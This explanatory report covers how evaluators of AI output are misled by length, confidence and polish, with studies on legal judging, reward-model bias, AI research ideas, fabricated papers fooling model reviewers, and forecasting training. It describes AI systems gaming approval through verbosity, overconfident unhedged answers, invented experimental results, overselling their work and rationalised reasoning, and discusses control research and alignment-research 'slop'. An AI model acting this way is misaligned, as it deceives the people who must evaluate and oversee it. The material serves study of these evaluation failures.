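Similar percentages can mean different things here because the baselines and questions differ. Quiz takers working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time, so Claude's 45.7% is a substantial increase in error. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when given no explanation, so 46.9% was an improvement. DeepSeek's 34.7% is close to the human persuaders' overall 35.4%, but the humans reached only 28.2% on the kinds of question that both groups faced.

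Wen and colleagues also counted "unsure" as a rejection, which lowers their acceptance rates. They calculated those rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, and these questions may have been harder than average for the judges as well. The set of questions changed with the reward model, which helps explain why the same model has two rates before RLHF, 41.0% and 46.7%.

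## Answer length and the evaluator's limited time

A reader with time for only a few checks covers a smaller share of a longer answer. If an answer makes n claims, one of them is fatally wrong, and the reader checks k claims at random, the chance of missing the error is

1 − k/n

A reader who checks five claims at random will miss one false claim half the time in an answer with ten claims, and 90% of the time in an answer with 50. Adding 40 true but irrelevant claims to the shorter answer would therefore hide a serious mistake from most such readers.

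Reading also takes time away from checking. Suppose a reader has 20 minutes, reads 250 words a minute and needs three minutes for each check. If an answer makes ten claims in 500 words, reading takes two minutes, so the reader can check six claims and has a 40% chance of missing the error. If the answer makes 50 claims in 2,500 words, reading takes ten minutes, so the reader can check only three claims and has a 94% chance of missing it.

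### When the formula misleads

Most readers check suspicious-looking claims first instead of choosing at random, so they catch odd-looking errors more often than the formula predicts. But a system trained on approval may learn to make its errors look ordinary, and readers who follow their suspicions may then do worse than if they had chosen at random.

The number of errors may also grow with length. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 50 claims contains five errors, and five random checks find at least one of them 42% of the time. Five checks of a ten-claim answer find its single error 50% of the time, so the longer answer is not much more likely to get past a reader who rejects the whole answer after finding one mistake. A reader who corrects the mistake and accepts the rest will usually leave at least four errors in place.

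Some extra length makes checking easier. Quoting the relevant passage from a source adds words, but it can save the reader ten minutes of searching.

People can also miss errors in the claims they check. If they catch such an error with probability q, the chance of missing a single error when checking k of n claims rises to 1 − qk/n. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI system, with tables in company reports. Participants noticed 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. At that last rate, someone checking five of ten claims would miss a single error almost 85% of the time.

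### How long evaluators spend

For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written documents for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a checklist for a share offering. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to make each document excellent, good or intermediate, so they knew which ones were meant to be better. They encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. The lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a document against a rubric and 1.9 minutes to choose the better of two. At the study's rate of $1,000 an hour for law-firm lawyers' time, 20 minutes costs about $333 and 1.9 minutes about $32.

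Many of the lawyers probably skimmed. In half of the comparisons, one document was at least about 600 words longer than the other, and reading 600 extra words takes 2.4 minutes at 250 words a minute. But each document appeared in two comparisons, so a lawyer did not have to read it from scratch both times.

Slower lawyers chose the better document in 71% of comparisons, against 65% for faster lawyers, but they may also have been more careful in other ways. Scoring with a rubric took more than twice as long as comparing two documents but was less accurate. The scores put the better document ahead only 54% of the time, against 67% for direct comparisons.

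The 2,784 participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. They may have become quicker with practice or paid less attention, or the first three tables, which were the same for everyone, may have needed more time. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, but once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, people who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

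Participants also accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one took more effort, because they had to supply the right figure each time. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

Neither experiment varied the time limit, nor did Wen and colleagues, whose judges had three minutes for reading-comprehension questions and ten for programs, so these studies cannot show how many more errors people would catch with an extra minute. The closest evidence is a 2022 study by Rastogi and others, cited by Beck and colleagues, in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

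### Length as a sign of quality

An evaluator who cannot check everything may use length as a rough guide to quality. Among the legal documents, the longer of the two being compared was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues then tested what happened when length was misleading. Twelve of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons in which the excellent document was unchanged but the model had rewritten the weaker one to be longer. The lawyers preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time before the rewrite and 43.7% of the time after it.

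If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, then half of the fall of about 27 percentage points came from the excellent documents losing the benefit of being longer, and half from the harm of being shorter. Length would therefore have originally given them about 13 points. They had done about 20 points better than chance, so length would explain roughly two thirds of their advantage. Some of that may have been deserved, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis. In the original comparisons, larger differences in length did not make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer document, which suggests that they noticed which document was longer more than how much longer it was.

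Appearance can also sway AI judges. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the choices of lawyers and AI judges from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.57 for the larger GPT-5.4.

### From a slight preference to longer answers

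Training can turn a slight preference for length into a strong habit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of the votes in Chatbot Arena. Singhal and colleagues (2024) showed that the preferred answers in training data tended to be longer, that reward models learned to score longer answers higher, and that language models trained with those reward models wrote longer answers.

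A reward model that learned only this 57% preference would score the longer answer higher by ln(57/43), or about 0.28. Under the optimisation formula given earlier, fully optimised training with β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 17. In practice, the reward model also measures other qualities, and training usually stops well short of the optimum. Wang and colleagues add that verbosity is an attractive shortcut because a model can lengthen an answer more easily than it can improve the reasoning.

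Rubrics can have the same effect. Lamparth and colleagues report that answers also grew longer in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric training. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. Length had no such link with criteria that reward leaving something out. An answer that includes more has more chances to score, and because most of the weight is on inclusion, it loses little for the errors it adds. This may help explain why Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became more complete but less factually correct.

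However, models trained on long answers do not always seem to win because of length. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 30,000 example answers that averaged about 5,300 characters, much longer than those in comparable datasets. An AI judge then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 user requests. The model won 30.6% of the comparisons. Length-controlled evaluation, which adjusts the win rate for differences in length, raised this to 32.8%. The same adjustment lowered the win rate of a model trained on a rival dataset, Magpie-Pro, from 28.6% to 24.1%.

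Yin and colleagues picked their example answers with a recent Skywork reward model whose scores depend only weakly on length. Among answers to the same prompt, Lamparth and colleagues found a correlation between score and length of 0.13 for general requests and 0.02 for mathematics problems. When they trained a small language model with this reward model, its answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, although a 256-token limit during training left little room for growth.

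### Reward models that punish length

Some developers have corrected for length bias so strongly that they have reversed it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and two versions of a right answer, a short one averaging 171 words and a long one averaging 477. An unbiased reward model should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is short or long.

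The oldest of the five reward models, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short versions but usually scored the long ones above the wrong answers. Several newer models made more mistakes with the long versions, sometimes giving a higher score to a concise wrong answer. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

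Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated long right answers from short ones, then removing it. This narrowed the gap between the long and short versions without making the reward models less accurate on the short version.

All five reward models also penalised uncertainty, tending to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this hedge to right answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Pressure to be brief gives a system a second reason to drop hedges, because they add words.

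### A length penalty and its side effects

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when developers simply charge a model for every word. They subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, the penalty is eight points for each additional 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with the same Skywork reward model that Yin and colleagues had used. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. They ran 600 training steps with no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, and repeated each version four times.

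They then tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, and asked it to state how confident it was in each answer. They also gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects.

| | Before training | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
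| Trivia answers correct | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on the trivia questions. The model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 points with the strong penalty. The gap grew mostly because accuracy fell, as confidence rose by only four points. Stated confidence also became less useful for predicting which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, and they would not have shown up in the multiple-choice scores.

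Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases like this, where removing one feature that a reward model overvalues pushes training towards another. They suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which the reward model probably already scored low. They did not directly test whether the reward model's bias towards confidence caused the change, and this explanation fits the extra confidence better than the lost accuracy.

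The size of the effect is uncertain. With the strong penalty, the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy ran from 29% to 52%, and the results for the moderate penalty were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The experiment used one small language model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Its answers were also short, so it is a poor guide to what would happen with long reports.

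A length penalty could also favour flattery. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, there was no significant change in how often the model gave in when a user questioned its answer.

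Shorter answers can also leave out things people need. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and others in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

### Why a fixed test set misses the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by counting how often it scores the better of two answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. The effect of a correction depends on the answers the language model tends to write, which may differ from those in the test.

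In the simple case they use for the proof, each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all measured in standard deviations. The original reward is the sum of the three, and the correction removes length. Suppose that, in the answers the model writes before training, quality and confidence are unrelated, but length has a correlation of ρ with quality and σ with confidence. Fully optimised training raises average quality by (1 + ρ)/β with the original reward and by 1/β with the corrected one. The same reasoning applies to confidence, so the correction has these effects:

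change in quality = −ρ/β

change in confidence = −σ/β

When β is 1, the correction lowers quality by half a standard deviation if the model's longer answers tend to be better (ρ = 0.5), and raises it by the same amount if they tend to be worse (ρ = −0.5). It also raises confidence if the model's shorter answers tend to be more confident. The reward model scores the same on the fixed test in all of these cases, because neither the test answers nor the reward has changed.

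A published correction for length had a similar problem. Lamparth and colleagues applied a method by Huang and others to the same five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. Across answers to many different prompts, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model picking the best of several answers compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When each corrected model picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one model and changed by less than a percentage point for the other four.

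To find such side effects, developers have to use the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, and then examine the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, and repeating the test with a different starting model. This would still miss a shift towards any unmeasured feature. Of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting reward biases, five showed quality falling in at least one setting and another 12 reported better quality. None of the 30 measured enough other features to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another.

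## Research proposals and papers judged before the results are in

Reviewers have to score a research proposal on its promise, and the surest way to check their judgment is to do the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 ideas from an AI system and 19 from human experts. Reviewers had preferred the AI ideas as proposals, but that preference disappeared once the research was done.

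### Ideas scored twice

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same team, described in the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, who served as authors, reviewers or both. Forty-nine of them each proposed a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated a large pool of ideas on the same seven topics. From this pool, the team took one set of 49 by automatic ranking and another by human choice. The team put all the proposals into the same style, and reviewers did not know who had written them. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and found no significant difference in feasibility.

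For the second study, Si and colleagues asked each participant to name some preferred topics, then assigned an idea from those topics at random. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
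|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas had led on all four and now trailed, although with only 43 ideas the final differences could be due to chance. A funder who trusted the first reviews would have favoured the AI ideas by about 0.8 points overall and ended up with projects that were no better and possibly worse.

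Testing an idea took much more work than the original reviewers did, since they only had to read a proposal. Participants earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and reviewers earned $50 a review, so testing one idea cost about $2,900 before computing costs.

The researchers who carried out the AI ideas do not seem to have done a worse job. Reviewers judged the two groups of papers almost equally faithful to the original ideas (6.4 and 6.5 out of 10) and gave their code the same average score. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and both groups made about three changes per idea. But participants with AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours against 113, which may have put those ideas at a disadvantage.

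### Why the scores fell

Before there were results, reviewers tended to assume the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was hard to predict. After the work was done, reviewers could see whether the method beat simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

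Some AI proposals also promised more than anyone could deliver in three months. One planned to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, and a reviewer singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgements. The same thing happened to five other AI ideas and to none of the human ones. Removing all six did not change the overall result, so they explain only a small part of the fall.

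In most cases, scores given before the work was done correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards. For AI ideas, excitement beforehand was moderately negatively correlated with excitement afterwards.

Nobody had trained Claude to fool these reviewers. The gap may have come from its general training on human approval, from picking the most promising-looking ideas out of a large pool, or from Claude being better at describing research than at judging what would work. Training a system on the reviewers' first scores would directly reward it for widening the gap.

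All the ideas were about prompting, and the model dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the quality of ideas from today's systems. The findings about reviewers' mistakes are more likely to still hold, because a newer model does not make it easier to foresee how an experiment will turn out. The second set of scores rests on much better evidence than the first, but it is still expert opinion and does not measure whether the work will matter in ten years.

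### Comparing ideas with later papers

A cheaper test is to generate ideas from old literature and see whether other researchers later published something similar. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, the model could search papers published before June 2023, and for the other half it had only the name of the topic. A program then looked for similar texts among 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. Each paper had an impact score:

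impact = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference

An idea received the score of its highest-impact match, or zero if nothing was similar enough.

Ideas based on earlier papers matched later work 81% of the time, against 42% for ideas written without any literature, and their average score was 2.5 times as high. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same rating for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10), and rated the ideas written without literature as more novel and likely to have more impact. One of these, a broad plan to apply game theory to groups of AI systems, received 8 out of 10 but matched no later work.

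Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29), while those it rated more feasible tended to score higher (0.25). Neither correlation was significant among the other ideas.

Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. The result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a truly original idea should also be less similar to what other people later publish. Jiang acknowledges that the test favours conformity and that an idea may score zero because nobody has tried it yet. A match shows that two texts are about similar things, not that the idea was right, and citations partly measure fashion. Llama's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the "later" papers, though this could have helped both sets of ideas.

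Evidence that doesn't rely on resemblance supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to improve on existing methods in seven research competitions. Ratings of how novel the agents' methods were had almost no correlation with how well they worked (−0.06). Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. In ten of 26 pairs, a judge shown only the final text preferred the rewrite, and letting the judge search the literature did not prevent this.

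### Finished papers and model reviewers

A finished paper reports results, which should make it easier to judge than a proposal, but a reviewer who sees only the paper has to take those results on trust. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 ran no experiments and wrote AI research papers with invented results, which three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed.

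Jiang and colleagues set the score needed for acceptance by having the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted about 32% of papers that year. They chose the threshold that brought the models' acceptance rate as close as possible to the conference's. At that threshold, the models accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the type of fabrication. At a slightly lower threshold, they accepted 49% to 82%. The fabricated papers therefore did at least about as well as real submissions, even though GPT-5 wrote them without feedback from the reviewers.

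The reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and accepted the paper anyway. At least one of the three raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of cases. When o3 raised one, it still gave the paper a passing score 26% to 52% of the time.

Telling the models to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. On a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that the models raised concerns about rose from 57% to 86%, but the share they accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. When the models were asked only whether a paper was fabricated, they were right 45% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model that flagged papers most often, o3, flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones.

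These models all came from one company and read only the text. Auditors who can also inspect code and logs do much better. *BadScientist* did not test human reviewers.

Raising a paper's score did not require invented results either. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text, in 80 real papers that conferences had rejected. Half of the papers were written by people and half by AI. Two smaller, cheaper models, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, reviewed each paper eight times with the old abstract and eight times with a new one.

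For about 38% of papers, the best of three new abstracts raised the score by a statistically significant amount. Testing three abstracts at the usual 5% level would produce this by chance for at most 15% of papers. In the successful cases, the average gain was 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. Scores for the research itself (soundness and contribution) rose more than scores for presentation, although only the abstract had changed.

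The success rate was above 50% for papers that the models had originally rejected and below 30% for borderline papers. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, because papers selected for low scores tend to score higher the next time. The new abstracts worked less well on 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*, raising scores significantly for four of them with Gemini and one with GPT.

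These reviewers were also models. Li and colleagues warn that a favourable AI review could sway a human editor, and AI reviews are already common. They cite an estimate by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 and people wrote 43% without AI help. Detection is imperfect, so these figures are approximate.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

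If reviewers rely on appearances, authors have a reason to put more effort into them, and the extra papers that result leave reviewers less time to check. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this loop as a mathematical game in which authors choose between exploratory research and research aimed mainly at acceptance, while reviewers choose between checking carefully and judging by quick signs of merit.

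In their example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, while quick reviewers do the reverse. An acceptance is worth 1 to the author, an exploratory paper costs 0.2 to produce and an acceptance-oriented one costs 0.1. If y is the share of reviews that are quick, the author's advantage from acceptance-oriented work is

−0.1 + 0.4y

Authors therefore move towards it once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers respond to their workload, which grows with the share x of authors who do acceptance-oriented work. A reviewer's advantage from judging quickly is

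−0.2 + 0.4x

In a model by Liu and colleagues, reviewers start to cut corners once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. Each shift encourages the other, so the community eventually settles into a stable state where either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors aim for acceptance and reviewers judge quickly. The outcome depends on where the community starts and how fast each side adapts. In the basic version of the model, 532 of the 1,681 starting points tested led to careful review.

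Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states, so publication counts look the same. But if an acceptance-oriented paper has only 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. The size and direction of this change depend entirely on the assumed ratio. With a ratio of 1.2, the value per submission would rise to 0.78.

Faster writing can make aiming for acceptance more rewarding than exploring, even when reviewers are careful. An author who submits two acceptance-oriented papers for every exploratory one would gain 2 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.70 from careful reviewers, compared with 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 for exploring.

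Bad habits are also hard to reverse. When all ordinary reviews are quick, authors do better by exploring only if independent careful audits decide more than 75% of submissions. Paying reviewers for careful work can restore good habits if the reward exceeds 0.2. The payments can end once enough authors and reviewers have changed, because each group then gives the other a reason to continue. If the payments end too soon, the community returns to its bad habits.

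Liu and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration. *BadScientist* and the experiment with abstracts support one part of the loop, that quick reviews by models can reward appearance. Liu and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that reviewers in the game check less when they have more to read. This is plausible, and ICLR 2026 had to handle 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews.

### Misleading safety research without sabotage

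Mistakes of this kind would matter most in research on whether a powerful AI system is safe. One proposal is to have AI agents take over more and more of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Each generation of agents would help people study the next. The agents would combine the evidence into an estimate of the chance that the new system is scheming, which people would use to decide whether to deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that such an estimate could be reassuring and badly wrong even if no agent intended to sabotage the research.

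Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Bowkis and colleagues think AI studies could contain fewer errors than human studies before review and still have more after it. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 human studies contain 20 serious errors and reviewers catch 15, leaving five. If 100 AI studies contain ten serious errors and reviewers catch two, eight remain. AI agents can also produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to read it quickly.

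Agents may also make mistakes that people do not expect. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also pick up clues to a text's author that are too subtle for a human reviewer to notice.

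Errors may also be linked across studies, because agents with the same training and underlying model are likely to share blind spots, and their human reviewers may share others. These links can change suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it could not would fail at the same time. Agents may eventually design safety metrics as well as try to improve results on them, and a flaw in one metric would then affect all the research that used it.

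In most sciences, later experiments and practical failures gradually expose errors. In alignment research, however, a mistaken estimate could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. In Si and colleagues' study, about 100 hours of work per idea was enough to correct the reviewers' first impressions, but the equivalent test of a claim that a powerful system is safe would be to deploy the system.

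Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but do not measure these effects, and how much the argument matters depends on how strong the effects turn out to be. Researchers can test many safety methods on weaker systems, where a failure does little harm and people can still judge the results. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but caution that methods tested this way may not keep working on systems that surpass people.

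### What breakthroughs elsewhere can show

Wentworth (2025) had already made a similar case in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Control research looks for ways to prevent AI systems from causing catastrophes even if they try to. Wentworth argued that "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is not, is a likelier route to disaster than deliberate deception. In this scenario, a company asks an AI system how to align a much more powerful one, gets a convincing answer that does not work, and builds the more powerful system anyway. Asking the AI to criticise its own plan may only produce more arguments that sound good, which are easier to find than a real solution. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, another writer's response to the post, calls this route to disaster plausible.

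A commenter objected that people would also test these systems on problems with checkable answers. If an AI system solved old puzzles in physics or biology and made surprising predictions that came true, people would know it could produce more than slop.

The answer in the discussion was that the same system could make real breakthroughs where people can check the results and still produce slop in alignment research, where they cannot. In areas that are hard to check, training would favour slop that appealed to the evaluators' biases.

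The commenter replied that a system with expert-level ability in alignment should at least recognize when it was producing slop. The next answer was that a system may not use all the ability it has. A language model that can write like an expert when given one prompt may write like a mediocre researcher when given another, because it is predicting what such a person would write. Even if a model can recognize slop, there is no particular reason to expect the model to avoid it unless training rewards doing so.

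A breakthrough that people can check is strong evidence of a system's ability. But greater ability gets a system more approval only if evaluators approve right answers more often than wrong ones, and a breakthrough in physics does not make anyone better at judging alignment research. Greenblatt's experience that AI systems oversell their work mostly on larger and harder tasks also fits the answer better than the objection.

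Neither side established how much of alignment research is hard to check. Much of it is code, experiments and mathematics, which people can test in the usual ways. The main difficulty is deciding what the results imply about a more powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well agents make such decisions by giving them the notes and code from partway through real research projects and asking them to continue. If the projects ended after the agents' training data did, the evaluators would know outcomes that the agents did not.

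## Forecasts and other tasks whose truth arrives late

A forecast that a company will go bankrupt within a year is almost impossible to check today, but takes a minute to check once the year is over. An evaluator cannot settle it now by spending more time or money, because the outcome has not happened yet. In the meantime, the evaluator can check the forecaster's sources and arithmetic, but careful forecasts sometimes turn out wrong and careless ones right.

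Finding flaws in the reasoning may not help much either. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 live questions. They marked errors such as overstated evidence and poorly justified changes of probability. The attempts with errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without, although 30 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

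### The Brier score

A common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 90%.

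| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If the true chance is q, a forecast of p receives an average penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from luck, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is zero only when p = q. Reporting the true probability therefore gives the lowest average penalty, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

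A judge choosing between the two forecasts today has none of these scores. The forecaster who says 90% sounds better informed, so the judge may well prefer that forecast. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had a similar bias, scoring wrong answers higher when they were not hedged. Training on the judge's approval would then reinforce the forecast with nearly three times the penalty.

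A single outcome can also mislead. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% will still outscore one who says 30% three times in ten. Over ten such independent questions, the forecaster who says 90% has only about a 1% chance of being ahead. Smaller errors take much longer to show. If that forecaster says 40% instead, it takes roughly 340 questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard deviation.

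### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers can get outcomes without waiting by asking a model about past events that it has never read about. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with the open model Qwen3-32B:

1. They froze a collection of news articles at a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. Every event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ended.
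2. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and decided whether each event had happened. The researchers dropped questions that it could not settle with high confidence.
3. Qwen saw only articles published by the chosen date and wrote four separate forecasts for each question. The researchers excluded articles without a clear date, which might have given away the answer.
4. Each forecast earned the logarithm of the probability it had given to what actually happened, and training favoured forecasts that scored above the average of the four.

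The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. If the event happens, the penalty is 1.2 points for a forecast of 30% and 4.6 for a forecast of 1%.

After training on 5,120 questions, the model took a test of 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A related model seven times its size scored 0.211. The smaller model's calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen, fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

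This training leaves little room for approval gaming, because Gemini never saw the forecasts and Qwen could not sway Gemini's verdicts with a persuasive argument. Gemini's mistakes therefore only add noise. However, the reward covers only the probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that rationalises the outcome. A well-trained forecaster's explanations may therefore deserve less trust than its probabilities.

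In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search for its own evidence. They trained it on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet money on events, each with a forecast date 7 to 90 days before it resolved. On 265 new questions the model scored 0.254, where lower is better, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256) and further ahead of three other leading models. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten all five. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues had left out any that bettors considered nearly settled, but the bettors still scored about 0.19. Training cut the model's calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 points, and the trained model submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79%.

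*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains AI agents using questions whose answers do not exist yet. Each day, the system collects questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 about the following day. The agents search the web and make their forecasts in the evening. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates Brier scores and uses them to train the agents. Over eight days, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

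An outcome cannot leak before it happens, but on average 36% of the questions had no outcome available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. If postponed or slowly reported events differ from the rest, the agents learn from a skewed sample. Han and colleagues also let the agents visit betting sites, so some of the improvement may have come from finding out what bettors thought.

### Leaks, noise and extreme forecasts

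The answer to a past question can leak through the model's memory, search results or the question itself. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) guarded against all three in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The third kind of leak occurs if, for example, researchers collect resolved questions in June and one asks whether a minister will resign by December. That question can have resolved early only if the minister resigned, so its presence gives away the answer. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only test questions whose original closing date had already passed.

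Afifi and colleagues filtered search results with a list of banned websites, a date check and a Claude model that judged whether each result gave away the outcome. Strict filtering also removes useful evidence. One question, with a forecast date of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June. The filter rejected a Wikipedia page on the negotiations because it mentioned a later date, and Claude Opus 4.5 relied on news from February. Claude gave a 35% chance, while bettors gave 11%, and no meeting took place. Weak filtering is probably worse during training than during a test, because a leaked answer earns a nearly perfect score and training then reinforces whatever search found it.

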